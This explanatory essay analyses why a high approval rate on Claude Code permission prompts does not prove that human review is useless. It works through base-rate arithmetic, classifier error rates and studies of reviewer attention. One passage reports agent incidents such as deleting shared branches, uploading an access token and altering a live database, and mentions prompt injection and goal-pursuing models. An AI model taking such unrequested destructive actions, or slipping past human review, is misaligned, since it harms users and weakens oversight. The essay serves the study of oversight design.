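# Why a high approval rate does not by itself show that an approval step is worthless

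## Permission prompts and what their approval rates are taken to prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on a computer, for example by editing files, running commands or sending data across a network. Some of these actions can do damage, so designers often make the agent ask a person for permission first. This request is called a permission prompt, and the person who approves or rejects it is the reviewer.

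People approve nearly all permission prompts. Many commentators infer that reviewers have stopped reading the prompts and that asking for approval is useless. Most of the numbers they cite come from one product, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which has itself used them to argue for moving approval from people to software.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a web application. The agent reads the relevant files, changes a few lines, and then has to check that nothing else has broken. To do this, it prepares the shell command `npm test`, a typed instruction to the operating system that runs the project's automated tests. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt that then appears, which contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question asking whether to proceed. The reviewer can approve the command, approve it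 and allow commands of the same form without further prompts, approve it and switch to an automatic mode, or reject it. The reviewer can add a comment to a plain approval or a rejection. Rejecting the command without a comment ends the agent's turn, but if the reviewer explains the rejection, the agent receives the explanation and continues working, so the reviewer can use a rejection to steer the agent as well as to stop it.

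### Which actions never produce a prompt

Much of what Claude Code does never reaches the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, file reads and text searches need no approval, while shell commands and file edits do. A built-in list exempts shell commands that only read: `ls`, which lists files, `cat`, which prints them, `grep`, which searches them, and the read-only forms of git, the program that tracks versions of code. The software checks the form of a command as well as its name. The search command `find` normally runs without a prompt, but it triggers one when used with an option to delete what it finds.

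Users add their own rules. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule forces a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. When a reviewer chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the program saves a permanent allow rule for that command in that project. For file edits, the permission expires with the session. One click can therefore prevent hundreds of later prompts, and the actions that run without them don't count as approvals. Deny rules keep rejections out of the count, because a reviewer cannot reject a command that a rule has already blocked.

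These settings are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026. The post reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because interpreters can run arbitrary programs. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic has also built a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the agent's access to files and the network and lets commands run mostly without prompts. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%.

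People see only the requests that remain after this filtering, and the filters change the mix of requests in different ways. The built-in list removes commands that are almost always harmless, so a larger share of the remaining requests are risky. A blanket rule for Python removes harmless and dangerous commands alike, and Anthropic says that such rules cover the commands most capable of causing damage. An approval rate is calculated only from the remaining requests, and it does not show which kind of filtering affected it more.

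Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, which adds another filter: a classifier (a second model that judges each action) replaces the human reviewer, who steps in mainly when the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent's actions. The approval rates below all date from before that change.

### The published figures

The approval rate is the share of all permission prompts, harmful and harmless, that reviewers approve. Anthropic put it at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 25, 2026), and has since said that the figure comes from its telemetry, the usage records that the software sends back. In the August 7 post announcing the new default, Anthropic gave 97%, with the remaining 3% rejected.

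The August post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code writes in plan mode. In this mode, Claude Code studies the code and writes a proposal before it edits anything, and the user either approves the plan or sends it back for more work. Anthropic interprets the contrast with command approvals as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely, but how much it shows about attention depends on how often plans and commands should be rejected.

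All three figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and both of the posts that introduced them argue for auto mode, the feature that replaces the prompts. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic has better access to the data than anyone else. But for the 97% it gives neither the number of prompts nor the period they cover, so outsiders cannot check how it counted or whether a few heavy users dominate the total. The rise from 93% in March to 97% in August is also hard to interpret. The two figures cover different mixes of prompts, because the models behind the agent changed between those months and the share of users with hand-written allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% therefore does not by itself show that users became much less vigilant.

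### The inference, premise by premise

Commentators have taken high approval rates as evidence against human review. The essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), in a section headed "Starting from a 97% Approval Rate: How Confirmation Dialogs Became Rubber Stamps", explains the rate by saying that people "quickly lose the patience to scrutinize each individual command prompt". Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, went further, citing the earlier 93% rate to argue that human review of an agent's actions is "not functioning as a meaningful safety control" and has become "a formality". The trade press made milder claims. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) took the 97% to suggest that many users approve without close review, and InfoQ (2026) described the 93% as "reducing the practical value of continuous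 human review".

Anthropic's own version is more careful than most of the arguments others have built on it. Anthropic grants that "most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands" but says that a 97% approval rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively". It is describing approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a reviewer answers many similar prompts. It does not call review worthless, and its March post concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

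Written out in full, the strong version has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Reviewers approve nearly every request.
2. Attentive reviewers would reject more of them.
3. Therefore these reviewers are not attentive.
4. An approval step with inattentive reviewers is worth nothing.
5. Therefore this approval step is worth nothing.

That reviewers approve nearly everything is an empirical claim, and the telemetry supports it, subject to the doubts about how Anthropic counted.

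The commentators assume that attentive reviewers would reject more requests, though this could be tested. The closest they come to supporting it is the 39% rejection rate for plans, which are different from commands. Whether attentive reviewers would reject more depends on how many requests deserve rejection. If three in a hundred do, a person who reads every word and never errs will approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably safe, and the safer they are, the fewer even a perfect reviewer would reject. The company still infers inattention from the approval rate, though it qualifies the claim with "suggests" and "many users".

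Those two claims together imply that reviewers are inattentive, but this conclusion is only as secure as the assumption behind it. It may still be true, and other evidence can support it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that "Confirmation fatigue is real" after citing Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, and he does not argue from the approval rate. The experiment was a planted test, in which researchers slip a known harmful request among ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer rejects it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* and Resilient Cyber also present evidence beyond the approval rate, and the weakness of one argument does not weaken the rest of their case.

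The premise that inattentive review is worth nothing is a different kind of assumption, one about value. A distracted reviewer may still notice a command that would wipe a disk. Whether occasional catches justify the interruptions depends on how much damage they prevent and how much time all the other prompts take, and an approval rate measures neither. Resilient Cyber moves from fading attention to "a formality" within two sentences, without estimating what reviewers do stop.

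### Harm share, catch rate and rejections of harmless requests

An approval rate combines decisions on harmful requests with decisions on harmless ones. Judging a reviewer requires looking at the two groups separately. The invented figures below describe one reviewer who answers 1,000 prompts.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Harmful requests | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 966 | 24 | 990 |
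| All requests | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%, the same as Anthropic's August figure. Three other quantities lie behind it.

The harm share, *p*, is the share of requests reaching the reviewer that are harmful. Here it is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. This base rate depends on the agent, the task and the filters, and the reviewer cannot influence it at the moment of decision.

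The catch rate, written *c*, is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects. Here the reviewer rejects 6 out of 10, so *c* is 60%. People who ask whether a reviewer protects anyone are usually asking about this number.

The harmless-request rejection rate, *f*, is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects, either by mistake or because the action was unwanted. In the example, it is 24 out of 990, or about 2.4%.

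Engineers who test automatic filters routinely measure dangerous and benign requests separately. For its classifier, Anthropic reports a false-negative rate, the fraction of dangerous actions that get through (100% minus the catch rate), and a false-positive rate, the fraction of benign actions that are blocked, which corresponds to *f*. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so its catch rate on that small set was 83%. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. The same post gives the 93% approval rate for human reviewers without separating dangerous requests from benign ones.

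### Harmful requests and unwanted ones

Everything in the table depends on what counts as harmful. From here on, a harmful request is one whose action would do damage the user neither asked for nor would accept. Anthropic's internal incident log contains examples. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code, to an internal computing cluster. In a third, it tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model took more initiative than the user intended. Harmful requests can also come from an honest mistake about what a command will affect, from prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page to redirect the agent), or from a model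 that pursues a goal of its own.

A request must meet both halves of the definition to count as harmful. A command that erases a folder is destructive, but it is harmless in this sense if the user asked for exactly that folder to be erased. A reviewer also can't always tell from the text of a command whether it is harmful. Anthropic gives the example of a push, which sends code to a repository elsewhere. The same push is routine if the destination is the team's private repository and a leak if the destination is public. A reviewer who reads the command carefully but doesn't know who can see the destination may approve a harmful request in good faith.

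An unwanted request, by contrast, would do no damage, but the user would still rather not have it carried out. For example, the agent might propose installing one charting library when the programmer prefers another, or running the full twenty-minute test suite when a single test would do. Rejecting such a request shows that somebody read the prompt, and it may save time, but it averts no harm, so it counts toward *f* and not toward the catch rate. All 24 rejections of harmless requests in the table could be sensible decisions of this kind. Anthropic's 3% covers all rejections, like the 30 in the bottom row, but it does not show how many of the rejected commands would have hurt anyone.

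## Why careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate

An approval rate depends partly on the catch rate, but when harmful requests are rare, the effect is so small that a reviewer who stops nearly all of them can have the same approval rate as one who stops none.

### The rejection rate as a weighted average

Suppose *N* requests reach a reviewer. The harm share is *p*, so *p* · *N* of them are harmful and (1 − *p*) · *N* are harmless. The reviewer rejects a share *c* of the harmful requests, which makes *p* · *c* · *N* rejections, and a share *f* of the harmless ones, which makes (1 − *p*) · *f* · *N* more. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the rejection rate, *r*:

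*r* = *p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Every prompt in the count ends in either an approval or a rejection, so the approval rate is 1 − *r*. The formula assumes nothing about psychology, so it holds for any reviewer, human or software, and any set of prompts. For the reviewer who answered 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, the first term is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 and the second is 0.99 × 0.0242 = 0.024. They add up to the 3% in the table's bottom row.

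The rejection rate is therefore a weighted average of *c* and *f*, in which *c* has weight *p*. If *p* and *f* stay fixed while the catch rate rises from 0 to 100%, the approval rate falls by only *p*. If one request in a thousand is harmful, replacing a reviewer who catches nothing with one who catches everything lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point, say from 97.0% to 96.9%. The difference would disappear if the new reviewer also rejected slightly fewer harmless requests.

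The same reasoning applies to the fall in rejections from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two reports. If the harm share was 0.1% or less in both periods, fewer rejections of harmful requests can explain at most 0.1 of those four percentage points, so at least 3.9 points must come from fewer rejections of harmless requests.

### Two reviewers at 97%

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 prompts, 10 are harmful. Reviewer A reads them and rejects 9 of the harmful prompts, along with 291 harmless ones. Reviewer B rejects 300 harmless prompts and approves all 10 harmful ones. The table also includes a perfect reviewer, who rejects only the 10 harmful prompts, and a person who approves everything.

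| | Harmful requests rejected (of 10) | Harmless requests rejected (of 9,990) | Approval rate |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Reviewer A | 9 | 291 | 97.0% |
| Reviewer B | 0 | 300 | 97.0% |
| Perfect reviewer | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100.0% |

Reviewers A and B each reject 300 prompts, so nobody could tell them apart from that total alone. Someone could easily match B's record without reading anything, since rejecting 3% of prompts at random gives about a 74% chance of missing all ten harmful requests.

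The perfect reviewer approves more requests than B but fewer than the person who approves everything. Because both of those reviewers are useless, no cutoff on the approval rate can separate good review from bad. If a manager took a high rate as a sign of negligence and asked for more rejections, the easiest way to comply would be to reject some of the 9,990 harmless requests.

Anthropic reports that its classifier catches 83% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of ordinary ones. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, it would reject about 0.5% of all requests and approve 99.5%. That is higher than the human reviewers' 97% approval rate, and fatigue can't explain it because a classifier does not get tired.

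### One number and three unknowns

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. The telemetry contains one number, *r*, but the formula has three unknowns, so many combinations of them give the same *r*. Each row below gives a rejection rate of 3%.

| Harm share (*p*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Harmless-request rejection rate (*f*) |
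|--:|--:|--:|
| 0.1% | 90% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 3% |

A larger sample would measure the approval rate more precisely, but all five rows would still fit it. With 10,000 independent prompts, the standard error of a 97% approval rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.17 percentage points. With 100 million prompts, it is below 0.002 percentage points. Publishing the number of prompts behind the 97% would therefore not help outsiders work out the catch rate. Breaking the rate down by user or by hour has the same limitation, because each subgroup has its own harm share, catch rate and harmless-request rejection rate.

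Learning the harm share would help less than one might expect. Reviewers A and B face the same 0.1%, and their catch rates are 90% and 0%. An analyst who also knew *f* could solve for the catch rate:

*c* = (*r* − (1 − *p*) · *f*) / *p*

This calculation fails in practice because it divides by *p*. When *p* is 0.1%, that multiplies any error in the numerator by a thousand. If the estimate of *f* is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, the calculated catch rate shifts by almost a hundred percentage points, from near zero to near perfect or the reverse. To find out how many harmful requests reviewers stop, somebody has to identify some and count the decisions on those.

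### The limit that an approval rate does set

The approval rate does rule some things out. Since *f* cannot be negative, the rejections of harmful requests cannot exceed all rejections, so *p* · *c* ≤ *r*. Dividing by *p* gives a ceiling on the catch rate:

*c* ≤ *r* / *p*

Suppose reviewers approve 97% of 10,000 requests, and 1,000 of the requests are harmful. They reject only 300, so they catch at most 30% of the harmful requests and let at least 700 through. They catch 30% only if every request they reject is harmful. If half the rejected requests are harmless, they catch 15%.

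With a harm share of 0.1%, the same formula gives a ceiling of 3,000%, which is uninformative because no catch rate can exceed 100%. The ceiling limits the catch rate only when the harm share is larger than the rejection rate, here 3%. It also varies considerably with the approval rate used. At a harm share of 10%, Anthropic's earlier approval rate of 93% allows a catch rate as high as 70%.

The catch rate also has a lower bound, but it is almost never useful. Because *f* cannot exceed 100%, the catch rate must be at least 1 − (1 − *r*)/*p*. At 97% approval, this is above zero only if more than 97% of all requests are harmful. A high approval rate can therefore show that reviewers miss many harmful requests, if the share of harmful requests is large enough, but under realistic conditions it cannot show that they catch any.

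The ceiling also gives a sound version of the commentators' argument. Someone can conclude from 97% approval that reviewers miss more than half of all harmful requests only by showing that more than 6% of requests are harmful. To conclude that reviewers miss more than four fifths, they have to show that more than 15% are harmful. Neither Anthropic nor the commentators who rely on its figures say what percentage of requests are harmful.

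### Base rates in psychology and computer security

Psychologists had the same problem in the 1950s when they tried to judge tests for rare conditions. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used the prediction of suicide to set out limits that apply to predicting any infrequent event. A year later, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) defined a test as efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than a clinician could reach from the base rate (how common the condition is) alone. Meehl and Rosen complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", which made most published tests difficult or impossible to evaluate.

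Their standard gives an odd result for permission prompts. In the example with 10 harmful requests, approving everything is right 9,990 times out of 10,000. If every rejection of a harmless request counts as a mistake, Reviewer A is right only 9,708 times, on 9 harmful requests and 9,699 harmless ones. Reviewer A therefore scores worse than having no reviewer, despite stopping nine out of ten harmful requests. But this score gives rejecting a harmless request the same weight as approving a request that wipes a database. Whether Reviewer A is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

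The formula for the rejection rate is standard in psychometrics. Vrieze's lecture slides, *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, give the share of people who test positive as *P*α + *Q*(1 − β), where *P* is the base rate, *Q* is the share of people without the disorder, α is the share of true cases the test detects, and β is the share of healthy people it clears. Replacing α with the catch rate and 1 − β with the harmless-request rejection rate gives *r*.

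Vrieze uses the overall rate of positive tests as the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a person who tests positive has the disorder. That probability can be far lower than the share of true cases that the test detects. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a study in *Psychological Science*, Meehl and Rosen observed that their colleagues tended to treat the two as equal, which amounts to ignoring the base rate. People who infer a catch rate from an approval rate make a related mistake. They use how often reviewers reject anything to judge how often reviewers reject harmful things, and ignore what share of the things reviewed is harmful.

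Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to computer security. An intrusion detection system searches the records of a computer's activity for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm when it finds them. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records come from an intruder. If the system raises a false alarm on one harmless record in a thousand, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it flags all 20.

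A system that detects everything would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at that false alarm rate reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to about 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of such systems.

Axelsson assumed the detection rate and asked how far to trust an alarm, whereas someone looking at Claude Code's telemetry sees how often the alarm sounds and wants to know the detection rate. Both problems involve the overall alarm rate, which in Axelsson's figures barely changes with the detection rate. With one false alarm per thousand harmless records, a perfect detector stays silent on 99.898% of records, while one that misses every intrusion but raises the same false alarms stays silent on 99.900%.

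Axelsson also calculated how often a record that raises no alarm is in fact harmless. The answer is close to 100% whatever the detection rate, because almost every record is harmless. Axelsson calls this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". Likewise, of the 9,700 requests that Reviewer A approves, 9,699 (99.99%) are harmless, and of the 9,700 that Reviewer B approves, 9,690 (99.90%) are. A company that defended its reviewers because nearly everything they approved was harmless would therefore have no better an argument than the commentators who dismiss reviewers for approving 97% of requests.

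### If harmful requests are common

The 0.1% harm share is invented, and a critic of human review may object that the real share could be much larger. The real share matters beyond the arithmetic because the rarity of harm also affects how closely people look.

Nobody has published the harm share of Claude Code's permission prompts. Two figures from Anthropic could be mistaken for it. One is that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May include at least one action that the classifier blocked. But a session contains many actions, and the classifier also blocks some harmless ones. If the classifier checked 50 actions in each session and blocked a single action in one session out of ten, it would block 0.2% of the actions it checked.

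The second figure is that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic took those sessions from a pool that its safety software had already flagged for review, so the percentage cannot be taken as the rate in ordinary use. Like the Gusto figure, it also counts sessions, so a session of a hundred prompts is included even if only one command was bad.

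Axelsson had the same difficulty with intrusions, for which real figures were hard to get, and used a rate that seemed reasonable. We don't need even an assumed harm share to show that an approval rate doesn't determine the catch rate. An approval rate of 97% fits a wide range of catch rates, and not knowing the harm share makes the range wider. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about reviewers from the 97% does need a value for the harm share, so the objection that the share is unknown counts first against that conclusion.

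If someone did show that the share was 10%, the conclusion would follow, because the approval rate would then imply that reviewers were missing at least 70% of harmful requests. But at least 7% of all prompts would then be harmful requests that a person had approved. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. For a developer who answers 50, that would mean three or four damaging actions every working day. Programmers would surely notice deleted files and broken databases on that scale, although they might not notice a leaked password for months. An average of 10% is therefore hard to believe for ordinary coding work, although this argument doesn't measure the true share. The share could still be high in particular places, such as a session in which an attacker has taken control of the agent.

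A broader definition of harm would raise *p*, the share of requests that count as harmful, more easily than a change in the agents would. If "harmful" covered every request that the user would rather not have carried out, *p* might well pass 3%, and the ceiling on the catch rate would take effect. But it would then limit the share of unwanted requests that reviewers reject, not the share of dangerous ones.

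## What a high approval rate can show

A high approval rate can be evidence, sometimes very strong, that reviewers are not paying attention. The strength of this evidence depends on how often attentive reviewers would have approved the same requests.

### Comparing careful and careless reviewers

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. Here the observation is a reviewer's record, the hypothesis is that the reviewer approves prompts without reading them, and the alternative is that the reviewer reads them carefully. If the ratio is 1, both kinds of reviewer are equally likely to produce that record, so it isn't evidence for either hypothesis. A ratio of 100 multiplies the odds of inattention by 100, which turns odds of 1 to 10 into 10 to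 1.

Suppose a programmer has approved 1,000 prompts in a row. Colleagues who do similar work with the same agent read every prompt and reject 2% of the harmless ones as unwanted. If the programmer were equally careful and had similar preferences, each prompt would have a 98% chance of approval, and the chance of approving all 1,000 would be 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion. Someone who approves everything unread would produce the same record with certainty, so the likelihood ratio favors inattention by about 600 million to one. The record is therefore strong evidence of inattention, even if none of the 1,000 requests was harmful.

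It works without any harmful requests because, when harm is rare, a record of approvals mainly reflects *f*, which here means how often the reviewer turned down requests that were merely unwanted. That reveals something about attention only if we know how often a careful reviewer would turn them down. The conclusion changes completely with that benchmark:

| Share of prompts careful reviewers reject | Chance that a careful reviewer approves 1,000 in a row | Likelihood ratio for inattention |
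|--:|--:|--:|
| 2% | 2 in a billion | 600 million |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 150 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1.1 |

The average rejection rate for careful reviewers isn't enough either, because some reject far fewer prompts than others. If one careful colleague in ten rejects only 0.01% of prompts, a careful reviewer picked at random has at least a 9% chance of approving 1,000 in a row, and the ratio falls from 600 million to at most 11. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, but 300 approvals of the same test command are much weaker evidence than 300 of different commands.

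Anthropic's users reject 3% of prompts, which is more than the careful colleagues in the example reject, and neither Anthropic nor the commentators show that careful users of Claude Code would reject more. Many users could still be inattentive. If everyone saw the same number of prompts, and half the users rejected 6% of theirs while the other half rejected none, the combined rate would be 3%, and Anthropic's suspicion that many users click reflexively might well be right. Rejection rates for individual users would show such a split, but interpreting it would still require a benchmark for how often careful users reject prompts.

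Closer review can raise the approval rate. Anthropic's classifier has a quick filter that errs toward blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, but the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. Similarly, a person who works out what an odd-looking command does may approve it when a hurried colleague would have rejected it to be safe.

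### Benchmarks for code reviewers

Researchers have tried to build benchmarks for a related task, the review of finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) written by AI agents. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so a general drift toward leniency cannot explain the rise.

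The reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling by 22% between the first and last tenths of their records. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern best, but they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more of their work and found less to comment on. The study has two benchmarks but lacks the most important one, which is how attentive reviewers would have judged the later code.

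### Rejected plans and rejected commands

Anthropic compares the 3% of permission prompts that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. The comparison shows that Claude Code users don't click yes on everything. But the plan figure is a poor benchmark for commands, because a plan contains many choices. If each choice has a 3% chance of being unwanted, and one objection is enough to send the plan back, a reviewer who applied the same standard to plans and commands would reject about 39% of plans with sixteen choices (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39). Real choices aren't independent and real plans vary in length, but the example shows that a gap this large can arise even when users review plans and commands with equal attention.

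*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan-level approval as a single decision that replaces step-by-step prompts. That decision gives users a chance to raise their most common objections. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents. Of these, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is usually easier to see in a plan than in a command such as `npm test`. Once users have corrected the plan, they have less reason to reject the commands that carry it out, even if they review each one carefully.

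Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 39% figure treats asking for a small revision as rejecting the plan. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and concluded that permission systems should distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. A plan rejection could mean that the approach is wrong or that one detail needs changing.

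The comparison would be stronger if careful reviewers judged a random sample of plans and commands from real sessions. If they rejected 39% of the plans and 10% of the commands, the users' 3% rejection rate for commands would suggest that users scrutinize commands less carefully than plans. If they instead rejected 3% of the commands, the rates would not suggest a difference in attention.

### Turning the prompts off

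Some evidence of inattention does not depend on the approval rate. Anthropic's June 2026 data show that many users avoid approval prompts through allow rules and prompt-free sessions. In the same data, 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

Broad allow rules are the strongest evidence of these, because a careful reviewer working on an unprotected machine would rarely allow every Python command in advance. The 62% is weaker evidence because it combines very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" for a test command is a sensible way to save attention, but turning off all prompts on a machine that holds production passwords is reckless. Skipping prompts can also be reasonable when a sandbox limits the damage. Three of the 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention in a controlled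 environment.

These data are about people who avoid prompts, while the 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still answer. If the least patient users have turned prompts off, a disproportionate share of the remaining approvals comes from more careful people. Broad rules and bypassed prompts therefore show that many users don't want to review each action, but they don't show how closely the other users read the prompts.

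*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In 80 of them, one cause was that the user had let actions run without approval, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. For example, a person who approves `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever the script contains, but the prompt doesn't show its contents. The reports cover cases where something went wrong or could have, so these counts don't show how often approval fails in general.

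### What reviewers report about their attention

Researchers can ask people directly how carefully they review requests, although people may overstate their care. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers they surveyed often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%.

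The surveys support the commentators' view that many people approve requests without reading them closely, but they also suggest that attention varies with the request. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 36% often approve access to the internet or external tools without close review, while 21% often do so for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files.

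An approval rate mostly reflects routine requests, and people who approve those without much attention may still look more carefully at a command that deletes a database. Testing whether they do requires showing them dangerous commands. When Anthropic planted such commands in a test, reviewers caught fewer of them as sessions went on.

### How long people take to decide

The time a reviewer takes to approve requests can help show whether they read them, regardless of how many requests deserve rejection. Nobody can read a long, unfamiliar command in half a second, so many half-second approvals of such commands would be strong evidence that the reviewer wasn't reading. Anthropic's posts on auto mode do not report how long users take to answer prompts, but two laboratory studies measured it.

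Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without professional software backgrounds to approve or deny each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions. They spent 142 seconds on average, about 8 seconds per action. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants approved 40% of those and 94% of the actions the task required, so they could distinguish many of the overreaching actions from the required ones in a few seconds each.

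Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs. Half the requests violated the user's instructions.

| Prompt design | Median decision time | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Description and exact command details | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
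| Full log of earlier steps and the user's instructions | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People with more information took longer and approved fewer violations. However, those who had the full log took the most time but approved more violations than those who saw the same facts organized around the consequence. That difference in approvals could be due to chance, as each group had only 20 people. If it is real, people with the full log spent some of the extra seconds piecing the evidence together, which did not improve their decisions.

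The two studies also include two groups with about the same approval rate but different catch rates. Yan's 34 participants approved about 73% of all requests, as did the volunteers who saw only a short description. Yan's group stopped about 60% of the requests it should have stopped, while the volunteers stopped 45% despite taking roughly twice as long per decision. The tasks were too different to show that faster review is better, because decision times, like approval rates, can only be judged against a benchmark from similar prompts.

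Long response times are especially hard to interpret because a prompt may sit unanswered while the programmer is at lunch. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median delay before review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined, and the researchers attribute the delay mainly to queueing. Very short times are more informative, except when the reviewer recognizes a command at a glance. A better measure than the average time would be whether a reviewer slows down for unusual commands.

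### Which prompts to remove

At a 97% approval rate, 97 of every 100 prompts end with the agent taking the action it would have taken without asking, whether or not the reviewer paid attention. That is a good reason to look for prompts to remove.

A high approval rate does not by itself make it safe to remove a category of approval prompts. Reviewers might approve 999 of every 1,000 pushes to a code repository, and the remaining one might leak the company's source code. The best candidates for removal are prompts for actions that people almost always approve and whose occasional mistakes are easy to undo. In auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because developers can review those edits through version control.

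People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily pay closer attention to them. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared, but it provides no evidence that fewer prompts lead to better decisions.

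Filtering can also lower an approval rate without any change in the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts, and a new filter removes 800 that the reviewer would have approved. The approval rate falls from 97% to 85%, although the reviewer still rejects the same 30. Someone who judged the step by its approval rate would wrongly conclude that review had improved.

A low approval rate doesn't prove that an approval step is useful. A reviewer who flips a coin will, on average, approve 50% of requests and stop half the harmful ones, but also block half of the legitimate work. For this reason, Yan reports both how many legitimate or required actions people allowed and how many bad ones they stopped, as do Hossain and colleagues. The 39% rejection rate for plans needs the same caution, because users may be rejecting plans that are unwanted rather than harmful.

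## Testing reviewers with planted harmful requests

Testers can measure what share of harmful requests reviewers stop by sending them planted ones. The catch rate, *c*, is the number of planted requests the reviewers reject divided by the number planted. Calculating it requires neither the harm share nor the harmless-request rejection rate.

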